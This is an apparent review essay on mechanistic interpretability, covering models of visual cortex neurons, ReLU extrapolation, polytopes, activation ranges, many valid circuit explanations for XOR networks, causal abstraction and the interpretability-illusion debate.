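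Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, fitted models to 14,504 cells in mouse V1, using tens of thousands of natural images. On images that the models had not seen before, the scores were:

| Model of mouse V1 | Fraction of explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model | 0.31 |
| Network with one convolutional layer | 0.61 |
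| Network with two convolutional layers | 0.71 |
| Network with four convolutional layers | 0.73 |

Du and colleagues estimated a linear receptive field for these cells, and it looked like a Gabor filter, a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. This filter is the standard model of an edge-sensitive cell, so the cells resembled edge detectors by the usual test. But a model of that kind missed more than two-thirds of their predictable response to natural images.

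Results from monkeys support the same conclusion. Cadena and colleagues analysed 166 V1 cells recorded in two monkeys and tried to predict each cell's response from the activations of VGG-19, an image classifier like InceptionV1. The first layer, which is closest to a set of simple filters, predicted 31% of the explainable variance. The fifth of the sixteen convolutional layers did best, with 51.6%. Cadena and colleagues concluded that a good model of V1 needs at least four nonlinear steps. Du and colleagues later reached 0.56 on monkey data with only two convolutional layers, and adding two more did not help. The two studies disagree about how complicated the cells are, but in both, one layer of filters was not enough.

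The shape of the filters may be part of the problem. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) fitted a network to 6,000 cells in mouse V1 and found common features that differ from the textbook Gabor filters. According to *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025), single V1 cells respond selectively to particular natural images in ways their responses to gratings would not suggest.

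The better models still use edge filters. Du and colleagues could reduce the first layer of their two-layer network to 16 filters with little loss. These were Gabor-like filters and filters that compare a spot with its surroundings. "Edge detector" fairly describes many of the filters in that first layer, but it doesn't describe how the second layer combines their outputs.

Cells' responses to gratings also carry some information about their responses to natural scenes. *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* (2026) arranged cells on a map according to their responses to gratings alone. The cells' average firing rates for natural scenes varied fairly smoothly across this map, although some cells responded more strongly to natural scenes and others to gratings.

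## What happens outside the range a network was fitted on

Training fits a network to examples from some range of inputs and leaves its output elsewhere unconstrained. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either off and contributes nothing, or on and passes its weighted sum along unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, the network's graph is therefore a straight line that bends only where a neuron switches. Because the number of neurons is finite, the graph has a last bend on each side and continues straight beyond it.

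### Fitting x² with straight pieces

Suppose a network has to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. A reasonable fit joins the correct values at neighbouring whole numbers with straight lines. Six ReLU neurons are enough:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 ReLU(−x − 2)

The network gives the exact square of every whole number from −3 to 3, and its error is largest halfway between them. At 2.5, for instance, it returns 6.5 instead of 6.25. Anyone who tested it over this range could fairly say that it squares its input.

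The last piece on the right is the line 5x − 6. At x = 4 it gives 14 instead of 16, and at x = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100. Using more neurons to make the pieces shorter helps a great deal inside the range and very little outside it:

| Length of each piece | Largest error from −3 to 3 | Last piece | Output at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 5x − 6 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 5.5x − 7.5 | 47.5 |
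| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 5.9x − 8.7 | 50.3 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 6x − 9 | Approaching 51 |

A component inside a network can receive an input outside the range it was fitted on even when the network's own input is ordinary. If two copies of the six-neuron network are chained to compute x⁴, an input of 2.5 is well within range for the first copy, which returns 6.5. But 6.5 is out of range for the second copy, so it returns 26.5 instead of about 39.

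### What trained networks do

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the same task. With twelve hidden neurons, a network's line can have at most twelve bends. As the number of training examples rose from 5 to 150, the error within the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better. Adding more examples from the same range can't produce the curve that is missing outside it.

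They also compared three nonlinear functions in networks with 64 hidden neurons. The ReLU network continued in a straight line. The network using the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

The third function was GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU neuron grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other, but the network grew in both directions, because some neurons had positive input weights and others had negative ones, and each group produced the growth on one side. The shape of one neuron's response therefore does not reliably predict the shape of the network's. At x = 200 and x = −200, the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct value is 40,000. Across a range of network sizes, 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew on both sides.

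ReLU networks extrapolate correctly when the target consists of straight pieces and the training examples include every bend. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues it with essentially no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not learn all fifty from examples that cover only three.

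### Whether generalising requires the exact rule

Rocha and colleagues draw a much wider conclusion from results like these. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data, and they apply this to logical reasoning and language models as well as to curves.

The contrast between x² and the absolute value supports the claim for tasks that need exact numerical answers, but many tasks need less. If the six-neuron network is used only to test whether x² is above 4, comparing its output with 4 gives the right answer for every number, including 10, where the output is wrong by 56. The description "detects numbers further than 2 from zero" therefore remains correct outside the fitted range, where "squares its input" fails.

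Rocha and colleagues discuss two awkward cases, one of which is GraIL, a network that predicts missing links in graphs of facts. GraIL scores each link with a fitted function, yet it works on entities and whole graphs that were absent from its training. They call this generalisation "graded" and say that it is not exact, which is true, but it is still generalisation in the ordinary sense. To refute their criterion, they ask for a fitted system that gives exactly the right answers under a shift chosen to break that system. A system that was right most of the time would fail that test, so we can infer little from the criterion about how often fitted systems are useful on new inputs.

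Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less familiar, networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards a constant output instead of continuing in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about runaway errors to networks that output unbounded numbers and have no normalisation, a step that rescales activations. They add that a plausible constant output may be more dangerous than a runaway one because people are less likely to notice it. The x² example is a reason to test a description outside the fitted range, but it can't be used to predict how a large language model will fail there.

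### Polytopes, and scaling an activation

With many inputs, the straight pieces become flat-sided regions called polytopes, each a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using these regions to describe what networks have learned. Each polytope has a code, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. For the six neurons above, in the order listed, the code is 101100 between 2 and 3 and 101000 between 1 and 2. Neighbouring polytopes differ by one neuron, so they usually compute similar things. The same construction works from any hidden layer onwards, with that layer's activations as the inputs.

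The proposal was a response to a problem with reading features as directions. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. In the simplest version of the directions view, an activation's direction gives its meaning and its length gives its strength, so multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number should not change the meaning.

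Doubling the strength of one direction can change which class scores higher. As a made-up example, let a be that strength, and suppose the cougar score is a and the cheetah score is 2 ReLU(a − 2). At a = 3 the scores are 3 and 2, so the cougar score is higher. Doubling a to 6 makes them 6 and 8, so the cheetah score is higher. Without the ReLU and the constant, doubling a would have doubled both scores and kept their order.

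Black and colleagues hoped that polytopes would show how far a direction can be scaled before its meaning changes. They predicted that the network's classification would change where the activation crossed many polytope boundaries. The prediction was only partly right. When they scaled activations down, they found a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero. When they scaled activations up, the boundaries became sparser, but the classification still changed.

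The made-up scores behave the same way. Their only boundary is at a = 2, but cheetah's score overtakes cougar's at a = 4, inside a polytope. The x² network has no boundary beyond 2, and its error keeps growing after 3. A network applies the same formula throughout a polytope, but its answer can change and its error can grow within that polytope.

Boundaries have some connection with meaning. To measure the density of boundaries between two images, Black and colleagues counted the neurons that switch on or off between them and divided by the distance between the images' activations. In the trained network, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the gap widened in later layers. An untrained network did not show this pattern. *On polytopes* describes how boundaries first crowd around the data points during training and later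 gather along the borders between classes.

Black and colleagues also sorted activations into clusters by similarity. In InceptionV1 and in GPT-2 small, an early language model, most clusters had one recognisable subject, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the codes alone also worked, and put "http" together with "https". However, they also used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small, and these seemed largely to have one meaning each. At least some directions therefore keep their meaning across many polytopes.

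### Reading directions after each nonlinearity

In the online discussion of the polytope work, one commenter replied that reading features as directions doesn't require the whole network to be linear. Researchers can read the directions after each nonlinear function, which turns one set of meaningful directions into another, and the circuit describes how. In the cougar example, a is one feature, ReLU(a − 2) is another, and the switch at 2 is part of the circuit between them.

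This is a good answer, and researchers usually describe circuits this way. They still have to find out which activation strengths a description covers. "More of *a* means cougar" is wrong when *a* is above 4, however carefully someone reads the next layer.

The same commenter pointed out that many transformers rescale the list of numbers at each position before every layer reads it, using a step called LayerNorm that subtracts the average and divides by the spread. LayerNorm turns (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into the same list, so a layer that reads only the rescaled list can't respond to overall size. Sharkey agreed that this should favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. The two can also coincide if every boundary passes through zero, because scaling an activation up then never moves it into another polytope. But LayerNorm doesn't cancel the effect of strengthening one feature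 while leaving the others alone, because that changes the proportions of the list.

Another commenter asked how polytopes could help isolate what photographs of sunny days have in common and then combine it with a photograph of a duck. Sharkey called this a major question to settle before polytopes could be really useful in explaining how networks work. A cluster can have one clear meaning and still combine several features, which clustering does not separate. For example, a cluster of ducks in sunshine is easy to label, but it doesn't isolate sunshine in a way that also applies to boats.

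Black and colleagues wrote in the paper that they were "not sure" the gains were worth giving up directions that hold everywhere. Beren Millidge, a co-author, later moved further towards directions. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a post labelled speculative, Millidge concluded that the representations inside networks are almost entirely linear.

### Regions larger than a polytope

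The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody could describe them one by one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states that, in sparse autoencoders, the set of inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron is too broad to match one concept, while the set that shares a complete on-off pattern can be too small. As a compromise, the paper uses the set of inputs that activate a few chosen neurons together, regardless of whether the others are active.

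Language models also seem to have much larger regions in which the output hardly changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". They recorded each prompt's activations at the last word after the first layer, then ran the model on mixtures of the two, moving gradually from one to the other. For dissimilar pairs, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign along the way, and most of those switches evidently made little difference to the output.

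The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, and were absent in untrained ones. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several families of language models, but not in Google's Gemma. They did not measure the size of the regions directly.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combined regions with directions. Their method divides a model's activations into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions and describes an activation x in a region as

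x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of the region, the columns of W are ten directions that apply within it, and z gives the distance along each. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one broad region covers films, and its directions separate the genres. A narrow region centres on the word "National", and its directions track the context in which the word appears.

This partly addresses Sharkey's concern, because researchers can now describe the parts of an activation separately. But each direction applies only within its own region, so sunshine might need one direction in the duck region and another in the boat region.

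Regions also offer a safer way to change what a model does. Adding more and more of a direction to an activation can push it far beyond its usual values. Shafran and colleagues instead move the activation part of the way towards a region's centre, so it cannot overshoot. In most of their tests, this steered the model better than sparse-autoencoder features did.

### When a neuron's meaning depends on its activation

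A single neuron's output also has a range, and a description of the neuron may fit only part of it. The curve neuron 3b:379 was harder to interpret when it fired weakly, and the "snow" neuron in ResNet-50 responded weakly to dogs. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports a similar pattern for text, where the tokens that activate a neuron have more in common at higher activations.

The usual way of checking a description misses this, because people look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this amounts to measuring recall, here the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the named concept. If the top ten photographs all show dogs, "dog" scores 100%, but so do "animal" and "living thing". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead measures the correlation between the description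 and the neuron's activations over all inputs, which also takes into account weak activations and photographs of dogs that don't activate the neuron.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues tested whether different strengths of a neuron's activation carry different meanings. They use "neuron" for a single number, positive or negative, in the list that passes between a language model's layers. They plotted each neuron's activations on news articles separately for four topics, and each topic gave a roughly bell-shaped curve. In the neurons most strongly associated with a topic, the curves had different centres and limited overlap. The curves overlapped much more in less relevant neurons and in early layers.

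Neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B is mainly associated with science and technology. Articles near the middle of its activation range for that topic were about computer chips. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the bottom included a story about gene-altered marathon racers.

To test whether these ranges matter to the model, Haider and colleagues tried to remove one category at a time. They defined a category's range as its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation 0.4, the range runs from 1 to 3. They then set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell in that range, and compared this with setting it to zero every time. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on two of their datasets, AG-News (the news articles) and DBPedia-14 (articles in 14 categories):

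| Model and dataset | Target category, whole neurons | Target category, range only | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Both methods removed the target category about equally well, but the range method did less damage to the other categories. For GPT-2, this is fairly good evidence that how strongly a neuron activates helps distinguish categories. For Llama, the other categories still lost about half to two-thirds of their accuracy, so the ranges overlapped substantially.

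The range method would have some of this advantage even if the ranges meant nothing, because it changes fewer activations. Masking randomly placed ranges that contain equally many activations would show how much of the advantage comes from this. The choice of zero also matters because these neurons' activations can be positive or negative, so zero may lie inside another category's range. Setting a neuron to zero could then add a false signal for that category as well as remove the original one.

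## Many gate diagrams for one XOR network

More than one description of a network can give the right answer on every input the network will ever receive. XOR on zeros and ones has only four inputs, so anyone can test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on XOR and other two-input gates. The networks were small enough for a computer to list the possible gate diagrams and test each one. Thousands of diagrams passed, and many were incompatible with each other.

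Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine a single setting of its parameters. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in a similar sense, so that only one explanation would pass once researchers had fixed the behaviour to explain and the test to pass. Researchers often write as if only one would, as when they refer to "the curve circuit" in InceptionV1.

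### Two strategies and their tests

An explanation in this study consists of an algorithm, such as "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)", and a location, meaning the neurons that carry out each step. Researchers can start with either part.

In the circuit-first strategy, researchers choose some of the neurons and connections, delete the rest, and run what remains, the circuit, as its own network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's, and a perfect circuit has an error of zero. They then name the gates, working forward from the inputs. For each neuron, they look for a cut-off that turns its activations into 0s and 1s that match the output of some gate applied to the 0s and 1s of the neurons feeding it. If no cut-off works, they abandon that reading of the circuit, and if several work, they continue with a separate reading for each.

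In the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues wrote down a formula for XOR and looked for neurons whose activations could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each mapping with interchange interventions, which swap the chosen neurons' activations between inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the formula's prediction, and they counted a mapping as perfect only at 100%.

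### The counts for one network

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits in it, with an average of 535.8 valid gate readings each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas by hand. Both fitted perfectly, with a combined 159 perfect mappings onto the network, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

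These totals are hard to interpret without seeing some of the readings. Méloux and colleagues list 24 of them for a second XOR network of the same size, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. All 24 belong to one circuit that uses two neurons from each hidden layer, here called P and Q in the first layer and R and S in the second. Two of the readings look like this:

```
First reading

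  x, y --> P (NAND) --+--> R (P implies Q) --> output (NOT R)
                      |
  x, y --> Q (NOR) ---+--> S (P OR Q)          not used

Second reading

  x, y --> P (NOR) ---+--> R (NOT Q)           not used
                      |
  x, y --> Q (NAND) --+--> S (Q AND NOT P) --> output (copy of S)
```

NAND is on unless both inputs are on, and NOR is on only when both are off. "P implies Q" is off only when P is on and Q is off. The next table gives the cut-off for each neuron and the values that follow from the gates when none, one or both of the network's inputs are on:

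| Neuron | First reading: cut-off | First reading: none, one, both on | Second reading: cut-off | Second reading: none, one, both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.003 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.321 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Q | 0.693 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.230 | 1, 1, 0 |
| R | 0.151 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.397 | 0, 0, 1 |
| S | 0.777 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.987 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |

Both readings compute XOR. They can assign P different gates because its activation has more than two levels. The activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. A low cut-off makes P a NAND gate, and a higher one makes it a NOR gate. The description "P is higher the more inputs are off" fits both readings, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only descriptions with two values, so part of the ambiguity comes from requiring P to be a gate.

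The readings also conflict over which neuron determines the output, and more careful wording can't fix that. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on (1, 0) but gives S its activation from (1, 1). Under the first reading, S is idle and the output should stay on, but under the second, the output copies S and should switch off. At most one reading can be right about this swap, but the circuit-first test doesn't include it.

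Some of the 24 readings are much closer to each other than these two, because the 24 use only six different sets of cut-offs, with four readings for each set. Within a set, every neuron has the same 0s and 1s on all four inputs, and the readings differ only in how a gate would treat a combination that it never receives in an ordinary run. For example, S in the first reading could be a copy of P instead of "P OR Q". The two gates differ only when P is off and Q is on, but Q, a NOR gate, is never on when P, a NAND gate with the same inputs, is off. Swapping activations can create combinations that never occur in ordinary runs, so it can distinguish between readings that match on all four inputs.

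The algorithm-first search, which uses such swaps, left far fewer candidates in the same network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted, with 12 perfect mappings in all. The number fell partly because this search considered only formulas made from AND, OR and NOT. Two of the four formulas are also logically equivalent rewordings of each other: "not (a AND b), and (a OR b)" and "not ((a AND b) or not (a OR b))". But the mappings differ in more than wording, because the search placed "a OR b" in either of two neurons.

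### Wider networks, more gates and a digit classifier

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two hidden layers of two to five neurons each. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

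A network with more neurons than it needs can often do the same job in several ways, so training it on more tasks might reduce the number of explanations. To test this, the researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on up to six gates at once, with a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly between one gate and four, then changed little. This gives some hope that language models, which use their neurons for a great many tasks, have fewer explanations, although the effect had already levelled off in these tiny networks.

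Changing the training helped less. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The researchers also found several explanations in networks with random, untrained weights that happened to compute a gate.

For a more realistic case, they trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. The large layers contain too many circuits to list, so they searched only the small network formed by the last few layers, using the earlier layers' activations for real digits as input. They found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. The complete set of earlier layers counts as one such circuit, so the whole classifier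 has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Several groups have since looked for alternative circuits in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) starts from the group of neurons that researchers would normally report and tests every subset of it. The models tested are pretrained, come from three families, and answer questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

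*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. A large model contains so many sets of connections that some very different sets produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer. This implies that a more confident model should have more alternatives, but the neuron study found fewer. The results may be compatible, because the proof concerns circuits anywhere in the model, while the neuron study searched only within one small group.

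Some alternatives are trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that doesn't affect the output produces a new circuit that is just as faithful. Requiring the smallest circuit would rule these out, but finding it is computationally intractable.

In other cases, the alternative circuits all exist in the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B, in which several pathways write the answer at the same time while the model reasons step by step. A researcher who reports only one circuit for that model has missed some of the redundancy.

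The choice of circuit matters in practice if people rely on it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations that a company might file with a regulator. It varies seven choices that an analyst could defend and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Two honest analysts could therefore file substantively different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

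Méloux and colleagues matched each gate to particular neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers also use more flexible mappings, which allow even more gate diagrams to fit the same network.

The theory behind such mappings is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, so that an intervention on one has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the other. A common way to find a mapping is distributed alignment search (DAS), which works as follows:

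1. Apply a reversible function to a layer's activations.
2. Let some of the resulting numbers stand for one variable in the algorithm.
3. Replace those numbers with their values from a run on another input.
4. Reverse the function and let the network continue.
5. Adjust the function until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions.

The function is usually a rotation, which keeps the mapping linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the function, any algorithm for a task is a perfect match for any network that performs it. The proof needs five assumptions:

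- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because an unrestricted mapping can work like a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so the mapping can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm would have computed at that point. After a swap, the mapping must return activations that make the network produce the algorithm's new answer. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and an unrestricted mapping can return them. A mapping built this way contains the algorithm whether or not the network does.

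Sutter and colleagues tested this with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. A flexible nonlinear mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The algorithm also matched the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task.

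This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. An untrained network has no method for finding the right name, so the method must have come from the mapping. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a network unless the same mapping scores poorly on an untrained one.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a small network that received two pairs of items and had to judge whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With flexible mappings, two algorithms matched the network almost perfectly, and one of them still scored above 80% on an untrained network. But a third algorithm, which copies the first item and works out the answer from there, scored near 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to a mapping network that was too small.

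Two of their results suggest ways to tell good mappings from bad ones. Linear mappings matched almost perfectly only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores rose during training roughly as the model's ability improved. A nonlinear mapping trained on one set of names had low accuracy when tested on another.

### Which mappings to allow

Philosophers know this problem from an older debate. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping is allowed, the claim that a physical object carries out a computation becomes trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the two debates and reply to Sutter and colleagues in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Geiger helped develop distributed alignment search.

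They also use the task of comparing two pairs. The natural algorithm has three XNOR gates, which are on when their two inputs are equal. One gate compares the first pair, another compares the second pair, and the third compares the two results. A ReLU network can do the first comparison with the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), whose activations are equal only if x₁ = x₂.

Suppose a circuit has only two intermediate values, one for whether the first pair is equal and one for the final answer. Applying XNOR to them recovers whether the second pair is equal, so a sufficiently flexible mapping also matches this circuit to the three-gate algorithm. To change only the first gate's value, a researcher would have to replace the functions that compute both intermediate values.

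Most people would hesitate to say that the second circuit uses the three-gate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that it does in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets someone control the circuit in the algorithm's terms, but they argue that a good explanation has to do more. People usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and only some mappings help with prediction.

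Their example is a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. A mapping fitted like a lookup table has no entry for arrows. The test with new names is the same kind of case, and the flexible mapping failed it.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the right restriction on mappings may depend on the kind of system and the task, and may not always be linearity. They cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude, an encoding that a linear mapping can't read. They knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model.

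They also find it somewhat reassuring that the flexible mappings were hard to learn. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first item, but not for the language models, where the mappings reached 100%. Their stronger argument is that a mapping should generalise, but researchers must still decide how different the new inputs have to be. Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have ruled them out.

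### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that linear mappings can mislead too. Their example is a network of three hidden neurons that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1).

The third neuron obviously carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in values from a run on 5:

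| What the researcher swaps | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher swaps only the part of the activations along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. The output changes to 5, as if this direction carried the input. But the swap pushes the second neuron to 2, a value it never takes in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

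They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. They used DAS to find directions that seemed to carry the order of the names, then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference disappears on average, and a larger reduction means it reverses.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
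|---|---|---|
| A direction in layer 8's feed-forward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the running list of numbers after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running list | 123.6% | 54.8% |

When the disconnected part was removed, the direction in the running list kept most of its effect, but the one in the feed-forward network lost most of it. Directions with an even stronger effect could be found after the feed-forward network's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the original direction in that network probably doesn't reflect anything the layer learned.

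Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and the test behind it. In the three-neuron network, lowering the second neuron by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so that combination is disconnected too. The third neuron lies partly along this combination. Removing that part and repeating the swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier, therefore fails the test.

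Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because a rotation swaps the illusory and real directions. They argued that real models are different because a similar rotation would have to mix parts such as attention heads and feed-forward networks, which seem to do different kinds of work.

The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the 46.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing, because only 4.2% of answers changed. They note that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter a great deal without changing the answer by itself.

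In an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object that such a direction only needs to return the other sentence's answer, and say that researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones. They are right about this experiment, but overfitting doesn't explain the result in the names task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence patterns.

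The measurements are not in dispute. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they changed 70% of answers through the running list and 4% through the feed-forward network. They conclude that the feed-forward network carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues found that its activations do separate the two orders, but mainly in the disconnected part, which can't affect the output. They think the layer probably plays no meaningful part in the task. Swapping the whole layer is a useful check for anyone who rejects the test for disconnected parts. If swapping one direction has a large effect and swapping the whole layer has none, the direction may be acting through a path that the model doesn't normally use. The layer could also contain two real signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely.

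### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether having many explanations is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, and several explanations can do that equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results.

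The comparison with physics works only for explanations that predict the same result for every experiment someone might run. Both readings of the XOR circuit give the correct output for all four inputs, so either can be used to predict it. But anyone who plans to remove S needs to know whether it does anything.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that people who want a single explanation can get one by choosing the smallest. In their experiments, choosing by size did not leave just one explanation, and they see little reason to dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They think stricter versions of causal abstraction are more promising, because these require a researcher to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

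Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose rules for moving from an experiment to a claim about how a network works. The starting point is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. Five principles follow:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a whole population of neurons, as a hypothesis.
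2. Check whether the network uses a piece of information as well as containing it.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the components depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and use it to reconsider the first choice.

The third principle applies most directly to gate diagrams. An ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing whether it is a NAND or a NOR gate. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform, then designing an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. The swap of S is one such intervention.

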